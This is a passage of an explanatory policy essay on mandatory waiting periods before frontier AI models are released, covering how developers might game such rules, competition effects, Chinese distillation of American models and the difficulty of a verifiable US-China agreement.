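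Competition can also affect safeguards directly. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it might relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable ones. If a careful company waits while a careless one releases, both could end up with weaker safeguards.

Developers can also avoid most of the delay by starting the clock early. Under the rule in Heron's story, Larkspur could file the fingerprint of a half-trained version every Monday from January onwards. By March, several versions would have completed the 30-day wait, and Larkspur could release whichever was good enough. Or it could file one unfinished version on 1 February, train it for another month and call the changes repairs, in which case the testers would have spent February on a version that customers never use.

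A limit on the number of filings would stop the first trick. The second is harder to stop because somebody has to judge what counts as a repair. A wait on research use is even easier to evade. If the wait starts when training ends, a company could use a late version of the model for its research before declaring training over.

### If everyone has to wait

Much of the developer's loss comes from waiting when competitors don't. Suppose Larkspur finishes Heron on 1 March and a competitor finishes its model on 1 May. If both must wait 60 days, they release on 30 April and 30 June, still 61 days apart. A shared wait on research use could even help the leader. If work actually stopped during the wait, a company one generation ahead would be 120 days ahead instead of 45.

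Patients and small defenders gain nothing from this, since they wait just as long. The argument addresses only the risk of falling behind competitors, which is probably what makes companies most reluctant to delay.

A waiting-period rule also has to treat all companies alike. Amodei's proposed law would cover only companies at or near the frontier, so a company just below the threshold could keep working at full speed until it got there. If a regulator extends the wait whenever testers find a problem, companies that search harder will wait longer. Fist and colleagues want any policy to avoid systematically disadvantaging more cautious developers, which here would mean giving every company the same tests.

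Foreign rivals don't have to obey the rule, but a day's delay for an American company may not be a full day gained for China, because Chinese companies learn a great deal from American models. One way is distillation, or training a model on another model's answers. ChinaTalk cites an Institute for Progress estimate that America's 16-fold advantage in computing power should give it a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation cuts that lead by about half.

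Suppose American companies hold back each new model from outside users for 90 days. If Chinese progress depended entirely on copying, Chinese models would also come out 90 days later, and the gap between released models would stay at seven months. If it didn't depend on copying at all, the gap would shrink to about four months. ChinaTalk expects something close to the first case, and thinks the true lead, which includes unreleased models, might grow. It also doubts that Chinese companies would necessarily pick up the sales American companies lost.

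Companies are now making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If so, Chinese companies already have less to lose from a delayed release, though they should fall further behind even without a delay. ChinaTalk doubts that the defences will hold, partly because a coding agent's actions remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden.

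Amodei's legal proposal lacks this protection because the company can sell its new model during the wait. A Chinese laboratory could start learning from the model's answers on the first day, while the company was still waiting. Under limits of this kind, ChinaTalk expects the United States to lose a good part of its lead but probably not all of it.

An agreement with China would solve the problem, but neither government seems interested. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, President Trump answered Amodei's first essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and Xi Jinping called the proposal a "Cold War playbook". Such an agreement would also be hard to verify. *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express notes that the 1963 test ban treaty left out underground nuclear tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly,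 nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The same article describes a mathematical model of a two-country race in which the leader pauses and the other country sprints to catch up. In that model, the sprint ends when the second country becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but cutting off its chips doesn't end it. Telling Beijing more about incidents like the attack on Hugging Face might therefore do more than stricter export controls to make it easier for the leader to wait.

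thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further if it caught up. How large a lead would be enough is a separate question. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how far ahead the country would need to be before it could slow down, and getting no clear answer. Without one, opponents can call even a 14-day wait too expensive, although it would use up at most 7% of a seven-month lead.
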